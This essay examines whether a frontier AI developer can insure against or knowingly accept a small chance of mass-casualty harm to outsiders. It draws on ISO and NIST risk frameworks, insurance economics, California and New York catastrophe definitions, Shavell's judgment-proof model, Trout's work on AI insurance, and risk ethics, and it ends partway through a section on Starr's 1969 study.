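# Can a Single Firm Transfer or Accept Catastrophic AI Risk?

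## Risk treatment and harms that fall on outsiders

Risk management means working out what could go wrong in an organisation's activities and deciding what to do about it. Banks and airlines do it, and so do frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of a developer's risks are ordinary, such as a flooded data centre or a customer's lawsuit, but some are much more unusual. Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very probably safe, but its staff put the odds at one in a thousand that, within a year of release, someone will use the model to help make a biological weapon and 5,000 people will die. Hardly any of them would be the developer's employees or customers. Can the company insure against that outcome and go ahead, or simply decide that one in a thousand is low enough?

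Real developers rarely have such a precise number, but the example is useful because standard risk management terms seem at first to cover it.

### Four responses to a risk

Two public bodies supply most of that vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, a guide to managing risk in any kind of organisation, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Risk treatment is ISO's term for what an organisation decides to do about a risk it has identified. BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, an online glossary entry, reproduces seven options from the 2009 edition of ISO 31000. NIST has a shorter list of four, and most of ISO's options fit inside it:

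- Avoiding a risk means not starting, or not continuing, the activity that gives rise to it. The developer decides not to train the model.
- Reducing a risk, which NIST calls mitigating, means making the harm less likely or less severe. The developer trains the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, filters its answers and restricts who can use it.
- Transferring a risk means arranging for someone else to pay some or all of the cost of a loss. The developer buys insurance, or signs a contract in which a business customer promises to cover certain claims (an indemnity).
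- Accepting a risk, or retaining it, means deliberately going ahead with the risk that remains. The developer releases the model knowing that the filter will sometimes fail.

In practice a developer adds safeguards, insures against part of the remaining risk, and accepts the rest. Residual risk is the risk left after the safeguards, and sign-off is the recorded decision by a named person or body that this risk is acceptable.

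ISO's list includes taking or increasing a risk to pursue an opportunity, an option that NIST's list lacks. This arguably describes releasing a powerful model better than "retaining" does, because the developer creates the risk rather than accepting one that already existed. It does so in the hope of revenue and whatever good the model might do.

### How insurance works

To transfer risk through insurance, the policyholder pays an insurer a regular fee, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. First-party cover is for damage to the policyholder's own property or business, while liability cover, the kind that matters for the 5,000 deaths, is for claims that other people bring against the policyholder.

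The promise has edges. The deductible is the first slice of a loss, which the policyholder pays. The policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a clause that removes a whole kind of loss from the policy, and war is a long-standing example. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at the company supplying a customer's underlying AI model. (The lead author works for an AI insurance company, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in how this market develops.)

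Suppose a developer has an insurance policy with a $10 million deductible and a $500 million limit, and courts award the developer's victims $2 billion. The developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $500 million, and the developer owes the remaining $1.49 billion. If the developer can raise only $1 billion in total, including the deductible, the victims receive $500 million less than the courts awarded.

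An insurer can make such promises because it makes many of them. Suppose it covers 10,000 warehouses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, and each fire costs $1 million. It should expect 100 fires a year. If the fires are independent, so that one does not make another more likely, the standard deviation of the yearly count is √(Np(1−p)), where N is the number of warehouses and p is the chance of a fire in each. This gives √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so about 95% of years will have between 80 and 120 fires. The insurer can charge each owner $10,000 for the expected loss, plus an amount for its costs, its profit and a reserve against bad years. With only 100 warehouses, it would expect one fire a year with a standard deviation of about one, and could predict its yearly losses only poorly.

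The total number of fires is predictable almost entirely because the fires are independent. If the correlation between any two of N warehouses is ρ, the variance of the total grows by a factor of 1 + (N−1)ρ. With ρ at just 0.01, the standard deviation for the 10,000 warehouses rises from 10 fires to 100, which is as large as the expected number. Adding more warehouses then barely reduces the standard deviation relative to the expected number.

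AI losses look more like the correlated case. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. Insuring frontier developers against a catastrophe is even harder because there are only a handful of them to pool.

The opening example shows how this affects the price. At $10 million a death, close to the figure US regulators use to value saving lives, 5,000 deaths come to $50 billion. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster each year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, a premium that a large AI company could probably pay. But the insurer must have access to the full $50 billion in the year the disaster happens. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that much money at risk, the cover costs $2.5 billion a year, fifty times the expected loss.

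Insurers bring such costs down with reinsurance, which is insurance they buy from other companies. A global reinsurer pools risks from many insurers. It can use the same money to cover Florida hurricanes, Japanese earthquakes and an AI developer, because all three are unlikely to cause large losses in the same year. It can therefore charge less for each. This works less well for a disaster that would also close ports and sink share prices, because the reinsurer's other business and its investments would suffer at the same time.

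### Who bears the loss

Even if the developer found the cover, signing the policy would not change the odds that 5,000 people will die. It would change who pays compensation. That matters a good deal to bereaved families, who might otherwise have to share whatever a bankrupt company had left.

An insurance policy can indirectly raise or lower the odds of harm. An insurer may refuse cover until the developer improves its safeguards. Trout and colleagues put much weight on this effect and cite Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. But the developer may also take less care because another company will pay, which economists call moral hazard. According to the note to ISO's list in BCMpedia, treating a risk can create new risks.

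Accepting a risk, or "retaining the risk by informed decision" in ISO's phrase, makes good sense when the company that decides also bears the loss, as when it leaves its own warehouse uninsured. It makes less sense when the risk falls on third parties, who are neither the firm nor its customers and never agreed to it. Customers can at least read the terms, ask for a discount or go elsewhere.

The standard definitions make this difference hard to see. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its guidelines concern risk "faced by organizations". On that reading, the 5,000 deaths count toward the developer's risk because they would bring lawsuits and ruin its reputation, or because it has made public safety one of its own objectives.

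ISO and NIST both take outsiders into account. ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone whom a decision may affect, and its process includes consultation. Organisations that follow NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) should record the likelihood and size of possible harms to communities and society, and make a "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or deploy a system. But that decision depends on whether the residual risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself. Even consulting affected communities is a step to take "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". A developer could therefore follow the framework, decide that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe was within its tolerance, and release the model without giving the people who might die any say. The wording of both documents may change, since NIST is revising its framework and a third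 edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in committee draft.

When a company imposes risks on strangers, the size of the possible loss matters, particularly relative to the money available to pay for it. A defender of the developer could point out that companies impose such risks all the time, as every haulage firm does when it puts a lorry on a public road. But a haulier can usually pay for the worst that one lorry is likely to do, and in most countries must carry insurance in case it can't.

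### What counts as a catastrophe in law

American state legislators have had to put a number on how large a loss is catastrophic. California enacted its law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Under it a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

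- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model, for this purpose, is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

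New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, covers the same three kinds of conduct, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since adopted a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

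These definitions are narrow. California and New York do not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a market crash after an AI failure would not qualify, however large the losses. Ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not qualify either. Both states also exclude harm from information that a person could have found elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

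The thresholds determine what developers must assess and report, but they don't affect what victims receive. SB 53 caps penalties for large developers at $1 million per violation, and New York's law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those penalties are for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow the company's own safety framework. A bereaved family would have to sue for compensation under ordinary liability law, which both statutes leave in place.

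Congress could also override the state definitions. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would preempt state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The statutory lists of conduct are too narrow for working out who can pay. For that purpose, catastrophic AI risk means, more broadly, the chance that an AI system contributes in any way to mass casualties or to damage of about $1 billion or more.

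### Three bands of loss

It is more useful to sort losses by who could afford to pay for them than by whether they exceed $1 billion. A rich developer might survive a $1 billion judgment, but no developer could easily absorb one of $100 billion.

A single developer could cover some losses out of its own cash, income and borrowing. Most of the AI incidents that Trout and colleagues list, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, seem to be of this size. The largest loss a developer could cover differs from company to company, and financial documents such as Anthropic's prospectus help outsiders estimate it. Below that limit, accepting a risk can mean roughly what it means for the warehouse owner, at least financially, because the developer that accepts the risk can also pay for the damage.

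Market-sized losses would bankrupt the developer, but an industry or the insurance market could still cover them. Transferring these losses gets victims paid in full, which the developer could not do alone. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. Developers could also share each other's losses by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Or they could issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

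A single firm cannot fully accept a risk of losses larger than its assets. If a developer with $5 billion "retains" a $20 billion risk, it bears only a quarter of it. The other $15 billion falls on the victims, so the decision is a kind of transfer to people who never agreed to it.

Some losses would be too large for any private payer. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which about $100 billion of direct damage erases several trillion dollars of economic output, because the disaster sets off a slowdown and frightened insurers withdraw cover. They compare it with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism insurance collapsed, construction froze and airlines stopped flying. They want purpose-built institutions to cover losses from AI-assisted weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. These might include a state backstop,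 in which the government promises to pay losses above what private insurance can cover. A government can pay more than an insurer because it can tax and borrow, but taxpayers, including the victims, then bear the loss.

The $50 billion loss in the opening example is well above the policy limits that even these optimistic authors hope for by 2030. It belongs in the last band for now, although its expected cost is only $50 million a year.

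Human extinction falls outside all of the bands because nobody would be left to compensate. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical column that imagines how lawyers might word the danger for investors, starts from a real report that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Even at far lower odds, no growth in the insurance market would make this risk transferable. The developer can avoid or reduce the risk, but if it accepts what remains, it does so on behalf of everyone alive.

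## Economic models of a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes

A developer with $5 billion that "retains" a $20 billion risk leaves other people to bear most of the loss. Economists have studied since the 1980s how this affects a firm's decisions beforehand about how much to spend on safety and whether to go ahead. They call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court might award against it, so even a company with billions in the bank is judgment-proof if it can cause a big enough disaster.

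Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gave the standard analysis. One of his examples is an electric utility deciding whether to build a nuclear power station. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the utility has only $100 million, so its owners can't lose more than that. They have no financial reason to fear a $5 billion accident more than a $100 million one. The utility may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger, and may then run it with too little care.

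### How limited assets weaken care

Some short mathematics explains the lack of care. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care each year, meaning anything that makes a disaster less likely. Let p(x) be the chance of a disaster that year, which falls as x rises, though by less for each extra dollar. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens. The expected cost to society is

x + p(x)L.

The best level of care minimizes the sum of spending on care, x, and the expected loss, p(x)L, where p(x) is the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. At that level, one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by one dollar, or −p′(x)L = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of harm changes as spending rises.

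Now suppose the law makes the firm pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, which lawyers call strict liability. If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than L, it can pay only A. In the version that Shavell (2005) used in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the firm faces a cost of

x + p(x) · min(A, L),

where min(A, L) means whichever is smaller. The firm stops spending when −p′(x)A = 1, which is too early if A is less than L. At that point another dollar of care would save its owners one dollar and save society L/A dollars. A firm whose assets are a tenth of the possible loss will turn down safety spending that would repay society nearly ten times over.

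A liability cap, C, is a legal limit on damages, and it changes the last term to min(A, C, L). A cap higher than the firm's assets does not change how much care the firm takes, because the firm could not have paid more than its assets. A lower cap reduces care further.

### A developer with $50 billion

In an example with invented numbers, a developer has $50 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $500 billion disaster. The chance of the disaster is 0.2% a year, and a safeguard costing $400 million a year would cut it to 0.1%.

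The safeguard costs $400 million and reduces society's expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so it is worth having. But the developer's owners can lose only $50 billion, so the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth only $50 million to them, and they skip the safeguard. They would buy it only if they had at least $400 billion to lose, which is the $400 million cost divided by 0.1%.

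The developer need not be reckless or mistaken for this to happen. It may know the odds exactly, and the courts may work perfectly.

The limit on what it can lose also affects the decision to release the model in the first place. Without the safeguard, the model causes an expected $1 billion of harm a year, of which the developer expects to pay $100 million. It will therefore release a model that earns it $300 million a year, even though the expected harm is more than three times as large. (Shavell's model counts only the firm's own gain. If customers also get far more from the product than they pay for it, the release could still be worthwhile for society.)

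Courts often apply a negligence rule instead, under which a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that this reduces the shortfall in care, because a careful firm escapes liability. Suppose a court would count the $400 million safeguard as reasonable care. A developer that installs it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, while one that skips it faces a 0.2% chance of losing everything. A developer will therefore pay for the safeguard once it has $200 billion, half the figure under strict liability. The developer with $50 billion still skips it. Under negligence, however, victims get nothing if the developer was careful, and the developer has less reason to ask whether the model is worth releasing.

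This ranking of the two rules depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, which uses up none of the money available to victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. If the firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on care would otherwise have gone to its victims, so care costs the firm slightly less than its price. In the example, there is a 0.1% chance that the $400 million would have gone to victims anyway, which makes the safeguard only $400,000 cheaper, and negligence still does better.

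### Adding $20 billion of insurance

Insurance would give the developer more money to pay for harm, but the developer has little reason to buy it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, seven-tenths of his premium pays for damages that he would never have paid himself. He may still buy it if he is worried enough about losing the $30,000, but an owner who cares only about average returns won't. Likewise, a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt the developer with or without a $20 billion policy, and the whole payout would go to victims.

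Suppose a law requires the cover and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Without the safeguard, the premium is 0.2% of $20 billion, or $40 million a year. If the insurer can check whether the safeguard is in place, it will halve the premium for a developer that installs it. The safeguard now saves the developer about $70 million a year, $50 million from the lower risk to its own assets and $20 million from the lower premium. In effect, the insurance adds $20 billion to what the developer has at stake.

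That is an improvement, but the safeguard still costs $400 million, and the developer would not buy the safeguard until its insurance cover reached $350 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and was also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

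Now suppose the insurer can't see what the developer does and charges a flat $40 million. There is almost no moral hazard here, although unobserved behavior usually creates it, because the developer loses everything in a $500 billion disaster whether or not it is insured. Its incentive to avoid one falls only slightly, because it has spent $40 million on the premium and has that much less to lose. Shavell calls this premium-related moral hazard. It reduces the safeguard's value to the developer by $40,000 a year.

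| The developer's position | What the $400 million safeguard saves it each year |
|---|---|
| Could pay the whole $500 billion | $500 million |
| $50 billion in assets, no insurance | $50 million |
| $50 billion in assets, liability capped at $10 billion | $10 million |
| $50 billion in assets and $20 billion of cover, with a premium that falls with care | About $70 million |
| $50 billion in assets and $20 billion of cover, with a flat premium | Just under $50 million |

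Ordinary moral hazard is much worse when the policy covers the whole loss. Suppose the same developer also faces a 0.2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, and could halve it for $10 million a year. Without insurance, it would take the precaution, which saves it $20 million a year in expected losses. With $20 billion of cover at a flat premium, the precaution saves it nothing, so it would not take it. A policy that barely affects care against the worst disasters could therefore make smaller ones more likely. It could also make the worst disasters a little more likely, since some of the same precautions guard against both.

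Much therefore depends on what an insurer can observe. In his nuclear example, Shavell distinguishes safety equipment, which an inspector can see, from the quality of the operators' training, which is harder to judge. Similarly, an AI insurer could verify that a developer filters its model's answers to questions about pathogens, but would have more trouble judging whether staff investigate strange test results thoroughly enough.

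A real premium would also be much higher than $40 million. In the previous section, investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting their money at risk, which is $1 billion a year on $20 billion of cover. The insurer needs the $20 billion on hand whether the chance of disaster is 0.2% or 0.1%, so the developer can't reduce this part of the premium much by being careful. Compulsory cover at that price would discourage companies from releasing models but do little to make the models safer.

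The calculation also assumes that victims always win in court. If they could prove their case only half the time, the safeguard would save the developer $35 million a year instead of $70 million. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that a company that doesn't expect to be liable has no reason to insure, and that compelling it to insure won't help, because premiums depend on the claims that insurers expect to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, want economists to separate the difficulty of proving a claim from inability to pay, which earlier authors often confused. More money to pay claims doesn't help a victim who can't show which model helped the attacker. Weil and Arnold think it will generally be feasible to trace AI harms to particular systems.

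### Requiring insurance or requiring assets

A government could instead require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets before it may train or release a dangerous model. Shavell's 2005 paper compares this policy with compulsory liability insurance, and the result again depends on what insurers can observe.

If insurers can see how careful each firm is, the best rule requiring insurance works better than the best rule requiring a minimum level of assets. An asset rule keeps out firms with little to lose but doesn't make the remaining firms more careful, whereas an insurance rule makes them pay for more of the harm they might do. An asset rule also keeps out some firms that should be allowed to operate. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. An owner willing to pay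 $100,000 for the right to operate might not have $2 million in assets.

If insurers can't see how careful each firm is, either rule may be better. Shavell gives an example in which an accident does 100 units of harm and a precaution costing 2.49 units cuts its chance from 15% to 10%. An operator with 50 units of assets takes the precaution because it reduces his expected loss by 5% of 50, or 2.5 units. If the government makes him buy insurance, the premium of about 3.7 units leaves him with about 46.3 to lose. The precaution is then worth only 2.32 units to him, so he drops it. Shavell chose numbers that make the decision close, but the example shows that compulsory insurance can make an activity more dangerous.

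Shavell worried about people who couldn't afford the insurance premium for a worthwhile activity, but he notes that companies can often borrow against future profits. If AI developers can do this, and if insurers can observe how much care they take, then requiring cover for the full harm is the right policy in his model. That policy is hard to apply to a $500 billion loss because nobody sells that much cover. An asset rule would also be hard to apply, since only a handful of companies have $500 billion of their own.

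The state could also order the developer to install the safeguard. Society would then get the safeguard's $100 million net benefit without anyone needing $500 billion to pay for the harm. But Shavell gives two reasons why regulation doesn't fully solve the problem. The regulator has to know which safeguards are worth requiring, which is difficult when the technology is new. And a firm that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for all of the harm that remains. In the example, a regulated developer faces a yearly cost of $450 million (the safeguard plus a 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion), while the true cost to society is $900 million. The developer would still release models that aren't worth the risk.

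### Trout's model of when insurers reduce harm

Insurers can also press their customers to be safer. Trout examines when this pressure outweighs moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded the work, and Trout says his employer did not.

The model starts with the level of care that firms would take in an ideal world, where they have perfect information and can pay for any harm they cause. In reality, inability to pay is one of various distortions that push care away from that level, usually downwards. Insurance reduces care through moral hazard but raises it through the insurer's own efforts, which may include inspecting the firm, adjusting its premium, leaving it to pay part of each loss, refusing to cover it, or paying for safety research. Trout says that insurance has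 a "net regulatory effect" if these efforts raise care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

Insurance can improve outcomes only by reducing the distortions, so they limit how much it could achieve. Its actual effect depends on the insurer, the customer and the market. Trout expects better results from insurers that specialise in one industry, especially mutuals, and from very large policies, which get more of an insurer's attention. He expects worse results when losses come from deliberate misuse, as with ransomware, because criminals change their methods and may prefer insured targets. The previous section's example, in which 5,000 people die after someone sets out to make a weapon, also involves deliberate misuse.

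Trout also thinks that insurers have more to offer when the victims are outsiders, and the most to offer in a catastrophe, because bystanders have no market choice. Customers can leave a company whose product keeps failing. Shavell makes a similar argument against requiring insurance for harm to customers, though it relies on customers knowing the risks. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes thinly funded start-ups that provide legal help through AI and whose possible liabilities far exceed their assets. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service.

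Trout applies the model to frontier developers and concludes that inability to pay is not the main distortion. This surprised him, because his earlier work had treated it as the main one. He asked whether the companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, and judged that the largest easily could but that several start-ups might not. He collected his figures in mid-2025, and developers' finances have changed a great deal since then. A later section looks at more recent figures.

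This conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure, which reflects how much insurers might cover rather than how much harm an AI system could do. A company that can easily pay $20 billion may still be judgment-proof against a $500 billion loss, as the developer in the example is. Trout's finding is better understood as a claim that $20 billion of insurance won't much change the behaviour of a very rich company. The example is consistent with this, since the cover raised the value of the safeguard only from $50 million to about $70 million. Inability to pay may still be important, though insurance can't do much about it.

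### Racing, copying and overconfidence

Trout thinks three other distortions affect developers more. He doesn't try to measure any of them, so the ranking is his judgment.

The first is the race for market share. Suppose the $400 million safeguard also delays the developer's next model by a month, and the developer loses customers worth $1 billion in profit during the delay. The developer now weighs a cost of $1.4 billion against a benefit of $50 million. But a rival earns most of that $1 billion instead, so it isn't lost to society. If every developer had to install the safeguard at the same time, none would lose customers because of it.

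Competition encourages some safety work. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. AI companies are all trying to eliminate them because doing so would win customers, whereas a safeguard against a one-in-a-thousand disaster wins hardly any.

Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would not change the race. Insurers would have to do more, such as refusing to cover a developer that lacks the safeguard. If the law required developers to be insured, that refusal would stop the developer from operating. He argues that insurers are well placed to insist on the safeguard because they don't care which developer wins.

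Insurers do care about their own costs, however, which limits how hard they will push for safeguards. In the example, the safeguard saves the insurer only $20 million a year in expected claims, because it would pay only $20 billion of the $500 billion loss. If one insurer demanded the safeguard, another could offer cover without it for an extra $20 million, and the developer would save $380 million by switching. An insurer can insist on the safeguard only if the developer cannot get cover elsewhere, which is one reason Trout favours a single insurer for these risks.

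The second distortion is that rivals can copy safety research. Suppose five developers each face the risk in the example, and a one-off $400 million research project would halve it for all of them. A developer that paid for the project would save $50 million a year and recover its money in eight years, but its rivals would get the results for free, so each would rather wait for another to pay. If an insurer covered all five for $20 billion each and paid for the project, it would save $100 million a year in expected claims and recover its money in four years.

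Car insurers set a precedent by jointly funding an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout admits that such cooperation is rare. If insurers compete, one may pay for research that others then use to offer its customers a lower price. The evidence that competition reduces safety spending is mixed. One study he cites found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

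Overconfidence, the third distortion, is especially likely with rare disasters. A founder who underestimates how often a chatbot makes mistakes soon finds out, but one who thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.02% when it is really 0.2% may run the company for decades without learning otherwise. If that founder also believes the safeguard would halve the risk, it will seem worth only $5 million a year to the company. Investors in start-ups favour people who take big risks, and the developer most willing to release a powerful model early may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

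Insurance can help here, because the insurer uses its own estimate of the risk. If it thinks the risk is 0.2%, it will offer the founder $20 million a year off the premium for the safeguard, four times what the founder thinks the safeguard is worth. But insurers have no records of AI catastrophes either, and Trout concedes that they have failed badly with dangers they hadn't thought of. They were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for the long business closures during the pandemic.

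Several well-meaning developers can be more dangerous than one. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't depend on greed or a shortage of money, so larger fines or more capital would not cure it.

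Trout's evidence for these distortions is weaker than his reasoning. He cites press reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These suggest that companies spend too little on safety, but a company would also spend too little if it couldn't pay for a catastrophe, and it is unclear from this evidence which cause matters more.

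### What the models leave out

The judgment-proof model assumes a firm's owners can lose only the firm's current assets. In practice, bankruptcy also costs them its future profits. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that the prospect of losing these profits can make firms much more careful, sometimes more than is efficient.

Expected profits can even reverse the result of the example. Suppose the developer has only $50 billion in assets, but investors value it at $1 trillion because they expect large profits. If a disaster wiped out the company, its owners would lose the whole $1 trillion, so the safeguard would be worth $1 billion a year to them and they would buy it. They would also buy it if the company could survive by selling enough new shares to pay the $500 billion. The disaster would then cost them $500 billion, and the safeguard would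 be worth $500 million a year.

This weakens Shavell's result as a prediction about care, but it helps victims less, because they can collect only what the company is worth after the disaster, when customers have left and regulators may have shut it down. A highly valued developer might have good reason to be careful and still be unable to compensate the people it harms.

The prospect of future profits can also make a firm less careful. Evans and Gilpatric found that if a firm is more likely to fail through poor profits than through a lawsuit, it takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. In the $1 trillion case, the safeguard brings the owners a net gain of $600 million a year, but that gain would disappear if the safeguard raised the chance of the company falling fatally behind its rivals by 0.06 percentage points. Trout thinks developers running at a loss are in this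 position, because they worry more about the next funding round than about a rare disaster.

A company that causes a serious accident may lose customers long before it runs out of money, which gives it a reason to be careful that Shavell's formula doesn't include. But the public may blame the whole industry, as it did after nuclear accidents. The careless company then bears only part of the reputational damage and can free-ride on other companies' caution.

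Other factors left out of the original model strengthen its result. Shavell notes that firms can sometimes shield assets from lawsuits, so that a court can reach less than A. A government might rescue a developer it considers vital to the economy or national security, or pay for the emergency response itself, which Trout calls charity hazard. The managers who decide on a safeguard may leave within a few years, long before a disaster with a 0.1% yearly risk is likely to happen.

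The founders' own beliefs are harder to fit into the model. Trout collects statements from the heads of leading developers who say that AI could transform or even end human civilisation. In 2023, for instance, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale at 10–25%. People who believe this could lose their own lives and their families as well as their shares. On its own, that should make them far more careful than the model predicts.

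But someone who thinks AI will decide humanity's future may also think they must build it first. A founder who expects a less careful rival to release a similar model a month later will doubt that the safeguard protects anyone, and may even think slowing down is more dangerous.

Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, the price of insurance is unlikely to influence them either, since a founder who wouldn't change course with $80 billion at stake is unlikely to do so for $20 million off a premium. Insurers could influence such a founder only if the law required coverage and they were willing to refuse it.

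## Moral arguments, safety norms and surveys on who may accept a risk

Shavell's models leave out the question of whether one company has the right to expose strangers to a disaster at all, even if its founder could pay for the damage. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who made that accusation in September 2026. Even someone who knows the odds perfectly may have no right to gamble with other people's lives.

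### Consent, authority and compensation

People who accept a risk on someone else's behalf can usually justify it by consent, authority or compensation. A surgeon has the patient's consent. A parent has authority to decide for a small child, and a legislature has authority to decide even for citizens who disagree with it. A haulier whose lorry knocks down a garden wall has neither consent nor authority, but can pay to replace the wall.

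The developer in the opening example, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths, has difficulty on each of these points. It cannot get the victims' consent, because nobody knows in advance who they would be, and its terms of service do not bind bystanders. Voters did not elect its executives. It could pay the families part of the $50 billion, but it could not compensate the dead. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that people who have already borne AI's costs did so "mostly without consent or return".

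California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk and leaves the limit to each company's own safety framework. That weakens any reply from the developer that the law permits the release and that legislatures do have authority.

A company's ability to compensate people for harm doesn't entitle it to endanger them. Compensation works well for property damage, less well for injuries and not at all for extinction, because no one would be left to receive it.

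It is hard to turn these intuitions into a rule. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's question of how small a chance of harming someone still violates their rights. If any chance does, nobody may drive, but if only actual harm does, a person may point a revolver loaded with one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger, provided the gun doesn't fire. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches.

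### Drivers, factories and unanimous consent

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. An absolute right would forbid nearly everything, because every driver and every factory imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. Hansson therefore allows exposure when it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

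Driving roughly passes this test. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and people who never drive still benefit from ambulances and food deliveries. An AI developer imposes risk on people who cannot impose a comparable risk on it, so its case for doing so depends on the benefits.

The benefits could be large. Suppose the model in the opening example also helps doctors save 50 lives a year, against an expected five deaths from the weapon (5,000 × 1/1,000). Adding up gains and losses favours release by ten to one, but this comparison leaves out who gains and who loses. *Risk Ethics* criticises utilitarian theory for treating danger to oneself and danger to others alike.

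Hansson's test applies to each exposed person separately. If the medical benefits and the danger fall evenly on everybody, each person is ten times as likely to be saved as killed, and the release could pass. If the benefits go mainly to patients in rich countries while the weapon would kill mainly people elsewhere, the release fails, even though the total benefit and danger are the same. The developer therefore has to show which outsiders benefit, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

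The unanimity objection is a sound argument against requiring everyone's consent to a risk, since a single refusal could then close even a bakery. If nobody can ask 340 million people one by one, somebody has to decide for them, but it doesn't follow that this should be the company that stands to earn the revenue.

A defender of the developer can add that withholding a model also has victims, such as patients who die of a disease it would have helped to cure. This is probably the best argument for release. Drug regulators face the same dilemma, because approving a good drug late can kill people, and so can approving a bad one. In most countries, though, the manufacturer does not make that decision.

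### What people put up with

In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used people's behaviour, rather than philosophical argument, to estimate what risks they accept. His *Science* article "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" compared death rates from activities people choose, such as skiing and hunting, with death rates from things they can hardly avoid, such as the electricity supply. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

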